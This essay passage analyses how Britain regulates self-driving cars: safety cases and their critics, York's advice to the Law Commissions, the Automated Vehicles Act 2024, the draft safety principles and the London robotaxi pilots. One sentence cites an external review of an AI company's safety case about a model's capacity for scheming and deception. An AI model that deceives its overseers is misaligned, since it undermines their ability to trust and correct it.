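McDermid examined the limits of such arguments with Simon Burton, who was then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody would predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. They define uncertainty as any departure from complete knowledge of the system, and describe three ways in which it affects safety:

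- Specification uncertainty is doubt about what the car ought to do in every situation it might meet, and about how much risk is acceptable.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, for example when a camera picks up something unlike anything in the training data.
- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument, including whether its evidence is sound and whether it will stay valid as the car and the roads change.

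They call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers the "semantic gap". For example, the rule about double white lines allows drivers to overtake slow bicycles, horses and road maintenance vehicles, but does not mention mobility scooters. A human driver stuck behind one would probably work out what to do, but a self-driving car depends on someone having anticipated the situation. A SEOC can narrow this gap, but it can't list every situation.

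Burton and McDermid also define a systemic failure as one that comes from how components interact with each other or with their surroundings, so a developer can check every component and still miss it.

Their proposals start from the lack of adequate standards. A regulator could restrict a car to tasks and places that existing standards cover. It could accept a developer's argument that other measures achieve the same level of safety. They think the centre's framework is for making such arguments. The regulator could also prohibit the car, which they concede "might seem draconian".

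Burton and McDermid call for "continuous regulation" after approval. Regulators would compare the risk that developers predicted with what happened, investigate accidents and preferably near misses, and change the rules in response. Regulators might also track how often people have to intervene, how often the software changes and how often the developer has to revise its safety case. Burton and McDermid admit that finding reliable early warnings will take more research.

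They also acknowledge a limit of the centre's framework. The developer's submission "does not directly address residual risk", the risk that remains after all precautions. The in-use regulator would assess this risk from experience, perhaps against a target such as one hazardous event in 10 million hours, which they note the EU has mentioned. At an average of 25 mph, this is one event in 250 million miles. The formula n = 3.0/r implies that cars would have to drive 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total, without such an event to show that they met the target. A regulator could spot a very dangerous car much sooner, but confirming that a car was safe enough might take years.

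Burton and McDermid conclude that regulation should define acceptable risk in terms that regulators can evaluate before deployment. This goes further than the centre did five months earlier, but they do not supply the definition. McDermid said in the University of York's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems* that their models "can be used to guide decisions" about deployment and had also helped identify research that was still needed.

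### Can a regulator trust the argument?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), from York, summarises her objection that developers are prone to confirmation bias. They start by presuming that a system is safe enough, look for evidence that supports this and tend to ignore evidence that does not. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the official report on the RAF's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 put much of the blame on safety cases and described a "culture of paper safety".

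McDermid has a stake in this dispute because he and Tim Kelly did some of the founding research on safety cases at York in the 1990s. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, describe that work as seminal. They are also at York, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, a practice that safety by design is meant to prevent. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, reporting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

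Other forms of approval may be no better. In a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. The Boeing 737 Max crashes a few years later suggest that aviation was affected too. The centre cited the crashes as a warning about complacency and about regulators who get too close to industry.

A more practical reply is to make developers argue against their own safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* holds that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for objections and discusses a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false. In the overtaking example, a separate team would try to show that the car will hit the cyclist or an oncoming vehicle. The centre did not ask for this, though it would have been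 easy to add.

The independent audits the centre did ask for are a weaker safeguard. They cover the safety management system, and a company can follow good procedures and still misjudge how safe its car is. The company would also supply the audit reports, and the centre did not specify how often. Outsiders can find more by reviewing the safety argument directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps that reviewers found in an AI company's safety case, although that case was about an AI model's capacity for deception, not a car.

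Such a review takes skills that regulators may lack. Habli and colleagues list an imbalance of skills between developers and assessors among the known problems with safety cases. Burton and colleagues thought insufficient competence contributed to Arizona's loss of control over testing before the crash in Tempe. To address this, the centre proposed a Committee on AV Ethics and Safety, with expert and lay members and minutes that would be public by default. The committee could challenge regulators' decisions and advise on whether a SEOC treated cyclists fairly. But it would only advise, and it would be unlikely to have time to find a mistake in a sensor test. The authorisation authority would need its own engineers for that, and none of the 46 recommendations covers hiring them.

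A well-made argument may also rest on weak evidence, such as a simulator that makes cyclists easier to detect than they are. Publishing the case would help little, because outsiders would see a summary without most of the evidence. In a survey of 4,860 British people that the centre cites, 68% wanted companies to publish full details of how their AI systems work, and 12% preferred to let companies keep the details private.

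Incident reporting is the best of the centre's safeguards because it tests the argument against what happens on the road, but it has two weaknesses. The centre defined notifiable events largely as departures from the company's own SEOC, so a vague SEOC would produce fewer of them, although traffic offences would always count. Also, a car that never detects a pedestrian may leave no sign that anything went wrong unless someone is hurt or complains. HORIBA MIRA's proposal that regulators conduct or witness tests addresses this second weakness more directly, because an independent observer can see a pedestrian the car misses. The centre's list of what the authorisation authority must consider doesn't include tests by the authority itself.

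## From the Law Commission review to the Automated Vehicles Act and London's robotaxis

In 2018, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles. Their review led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. McDermid contributed early on, mostly through the research programme he directed at York, which was one of many respondents.

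### York's advice to the Law Commissions

The Commissions' first consultation closed in February 2019 with 178 responses, according to PoliticsHome. That June the Commissions said they could begin work on a safety assurance scheme, and McDermid welcomed the plan the same day in a comment that the University of York published. He called for a "dynamic assurance method" because software updates would change cars after approval, and he expected cars eventually to keep learning on the road, even if the first ones did not. This implies that a company would have to keep renewing its argument for safety instead of passing a test once.

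McDermid also wanted extra training for users-in-charge. The British driving test largely checks whether people can control a car, and it tests their response to threats only while they are driving. He described the user-in-charge as someone who monitors in case of emergencies, but the Commissions later proposed that a car that needs monitoring should not count as self-driving. Under their definition, a user-in-charge might be reading when the car signals them to take over, and would then have to work out what was happening on the road, perhaps in as little as ten seconds. This skill is different from monitoring and probably harder, so the case for training is at least as strong.

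York gave more detailed answers to the third consultation, which ran from December 2020 to March 2021. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, quotes these answers under the name of McDermid's programme without identifying who wrote them.

York argued that regulators should approve driving software only as part of a particular vehicle. The same software performs differently with other brakes, steering or suspension, and even the paint can affect a radar, depending on where it is mounted. York also thought that regulators should witness other people's safety tests rather than run their own. Regulators usually lack the resources to test well, and a test that shows how a car performed without showing why will miss many problems. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, wanted the regulator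 to test the whole vehicle extensively. HORIBA MIRA's 2022 framework, which York helped to write, would allow either approach.

York favoured a blend of measures for the safety standard. The developer Five, which McDermid advised, called a blend "impracticable", because a regulator would not know what to do with a car that met one standard and failed another. York also wanted regulators to work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission on discrimination, which it thought could arise at any stage of development, not only from training data.

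York was in a minority on what should happen when a user-in-charge fails to respond. It wanted a car to count as self-driving only if the car could then at least stop outside a live lane of traffic. The Commissions had rejected a similar rule in their consultation paper, partly because people disagreed about what counts as a safe stop on a motorway.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), agrees with York on several points. It favours approving a whole vehicle over approving a driving system on its own, and it includes a safety case and an equality impact assessment in the authorisation assessment. But carmakers and Five had also warned against separating the system from the vehicle. The Commissions had proposed safety cases before York responded, and 56 of the 73 respondents to that question agreed with the whole proposal. The documents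 show that the Commissions consulted and quoted York, but not that York changed the Commissions' views.

### What the Act requires

The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. It sets a two-part "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and that feature must be able to let it do so safely and legally.

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that a vehicle first needs type approval, which establishes that it meets technical standards, and then authorisation, which establishes that it can drive itself on British roads. The Act also provides for authorised self-driving entities and licensed operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge. Once vehicles are on the road, the government can demand safety data and penalise companies. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them,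 much as McDermid urged in 2018.

The Act does not require a safety case. It leaves the details of authorisation to regulations, and in June 2026 the Department was still promising to consult on the process. The clearest requirement is in a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. A manufacturer would need a safety case and a safety management system, and officials would check both at type approval. The Department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. McDermid's preferred method may therefore become compulsory in Britain through an international rule.

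The table compares the main proposals in the centre's 2022 document, on which McDermid advised, with the Act and the rules that have followed it.

| Proposal in 2022 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Regulation of vehicles in use, with powers to act against companies | Adopted in the Act |
| Independent investigation of incidents | Adopted in the Act |
| Attention to how risk falls on different road users | Adopted in the draft safety principles |
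| No single numerical threshold for safety | Adopted in the draft safety principles |
| Safety case report and safety management system | Left to regulations, including the draft UN regulation |
| A public Safe and Ethical Operating Concept (SEOC) for each vehicle | Absent from the Act and the draft principles |
| Committee on AV Ethics and Safety | Absent from the Act |

The matches are weak evidence of the centre's influence. The Commissions' joint report, published in January 2022, months before the centre's document, had already recommended an in-use regulator, collision investigation and safety cases. The centre's most distinctive ideas, the SEOC and the committee, were not adopted.

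The loss of the SEOC matters because developers will have to decide which of a vehicle's duties takes priority, and the draft principles do not require them to publish that decision. The principles require every vehicle to follow traffic law and to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, but do not rank these duties for cases where they conflict, such as when a police officer waves a driverless taxi through a red light.

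### How good is a careful and competent driver?

Section 2 of the Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, to which the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

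The Commissions had found no agreement on such a standard. Of the 89 respondents who commented, 24 wanted cars to be safer than the average human driver, 22 wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, and five wanted them to be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38 rejected all three options. The Commissions left the decision to ministers, and the UK government then proposed the competent and careful standard, arguing that such a driver is safer than the average one. In the consultation on this proposal, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it.

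The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025. *Automated vehicles* (2026), its summary of the answers, lists 80 responses and none under academia, so York does not seem to have responded as a university, although an academic could have replied as an individual. Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that do not get tired or distracted. Others worried that a higher standard would raise costs and delay cars that could prevent injuries.

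In June 2026 the Department proposed the lowest level the Act allows, equivalence to a careful and competent driver. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that the draft UN regulation uses the same one. These are reasonable grounds for avoiding a separate British rule, but the standard the Department chose is almost as poorly defined. The Department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses. People in its public workshops moderately supported the phrase but often found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority has been more specific in its work on automated lane keeping, using as its model a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

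The Department solves this by describing behaviour instead of results. Its ten draft principles include keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and staying within the vehicle's design limits. Two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test for humans, have adapted the framework driving examiners use so that it applies to automated vehicles. They intend to use it first to assess vehicles for commercial pilot schemes.

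The Department rejected a numerical target because the early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Human crash rates also vary by type of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and crash figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisations. The objection about fleet size is sound for now. If 24 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need about 43 years to cover the 38 million injury-free miles that would show they match Britain's average rate of serious injuries. A thousand taxis driving the same daily distance could do it in just over a year, so a target may be practical for a large commercial service even though it isn't for a pilot.

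Observing how a vehicle drives in some situations may not show how it will drive in others. The Department reasons that if individual vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, the whole fleet will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can judge a person from a short drive because people who steer well and notice cyclists in one street will usually do so in the next, but software may not be as consistent. Several respondents pointed out that machines make different mistakes from people, and a fleet running the same software could repeat one mistake everywhere. A good driving assessment therefore still needs a safety case to explain why the vehicle should behave as well in situations the examiners did not see.

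In response to the call for evidence, some developers and other companies argued that comparisons with human drivers were unnecessary because the safety case under the UN regulation would be enough. Critics replied that the government already relied too heavily on safety cases that manufacturers write themselves, and compared this unfavourably with the way it licenses drivers and regulates medicines. Safety cases would be much less useful if companies used them to avoid comparison with anything else.

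Under the tenth draft principle, comparisons with human drivers should also use data that come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This fits the legal standard better than an average of all drivers, but a company may be unable to calculate the crash rate of such drivers without figures for their mileage.

The draft principles cover neither of McDermid's 2019 requests. The Department says other rules will cover the handover to a user-in-charge, and that conditions of authorisation can require companies to keep their software up to date. But the dynamic assurance McDermid asked for would also require evidence that each significant update is safe, and the consultation paper does not explain who would check that evidence.

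The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the Department expects the full framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Robotaxis before the full framework

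The government did not want to wait that long for passenger services, and planned to let companies run small commercial pilots with nobody at the wheel from spring 2026 (Fortune, 2025). Waymo then said it would begin a London pilot in April and could open to the public as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Those dates depended on a change in regulations, which the government had promised only for the second half of the year.

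When Waymo announced its plans in January, the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, held a briefing on the evidence. Its notice, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, lists McDermid as a speaker alongside Jack Stilgoe, who had also helped to shape the centre's 2022 recommendations, and two specialists in how people interact with vehicles. The questions covered the technology's limits in unpredictable cities, its safety compared with human drivers, and the rules Britain still needed. The notice does not quote the speakers, so it is evidence of McDermid's standing as an expert but not of his opinion of the London plans.

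Waymo did not open its service in September. That month, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Uber and Wayve had become the latest companies to start testing in London. In October, *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reported that a couple of dozen vehicles were on test in the city, all with safety drivers. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, had overtaken one that was stuck in a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

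A more serious incident happened on the Old Kent Road on 27 June, when a Waymo car leaving a queue of traffic to turn right collided with an oncoming motorbike, according to a July post by O'Malley (2026). A photograph shared online does not show whether the software or the safety driver was in control, or who had right of way, though many people who saw it took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. An investigator would need the car's records, which is why McDermid's 2018 request for common standards on incident recorders still matters.

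Ministers mainly make an economic case for starting early. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander, quoted in The Week's *Driverless taxis*, said the cars could bring jobs and investment and help make Britain a world leader in the technology. Wolmar objects that ministers have predicted 38,000 new jobs without explaining where the jobs would come from, and that thousands of drivers could lose theirs.

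Five developers also told the Law Commissions that too high an initial standard would keep cars off the road, while a lower one would let them become safer through real-world experience. This is plausible, since companies do find problems on the road that they missed in simulation. But other road users would bear some of the risk while the cars improved, and most of them would not have agreed to it. TfL told the Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in London in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. A pilot there that made passengers safer but slightly increased the danger to cyclists could easily do more harm than good.

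London has limited power to prevent this. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government decides whether companies may test in the city, and that TfL has no say. The government also issues permits for passenger services under the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026 (London Assembly, 2026). TfL must consent before an operator can receive a permit for London, but in October it had still not given a date for publishing its guidance on consent.

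The committee wants the government to give TfL the licensing power, since TfL already licenses taxis and minicabs. It was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets, and it heard from San Francisco's former transport director, who questioned the companies' claims. It also heard that some cars had hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres or interacted poorly with emergency services. The vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and the committee found no convincing plan for helping a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted when there is no driver.

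Local control would not make the software any safer, and differing local rules could make it harder to run a service across city boundaries. The committee's demand for data sharing is easier to defend, because the developers' own argument depends on learning from the road. A company that keeps its near misses to itself may improve its own cars, but TfL will not find out which junctions cause them problems, and other developers will not learn from its mistakes. TfL could already withhold consent from any operator without a clear plan to share that information.
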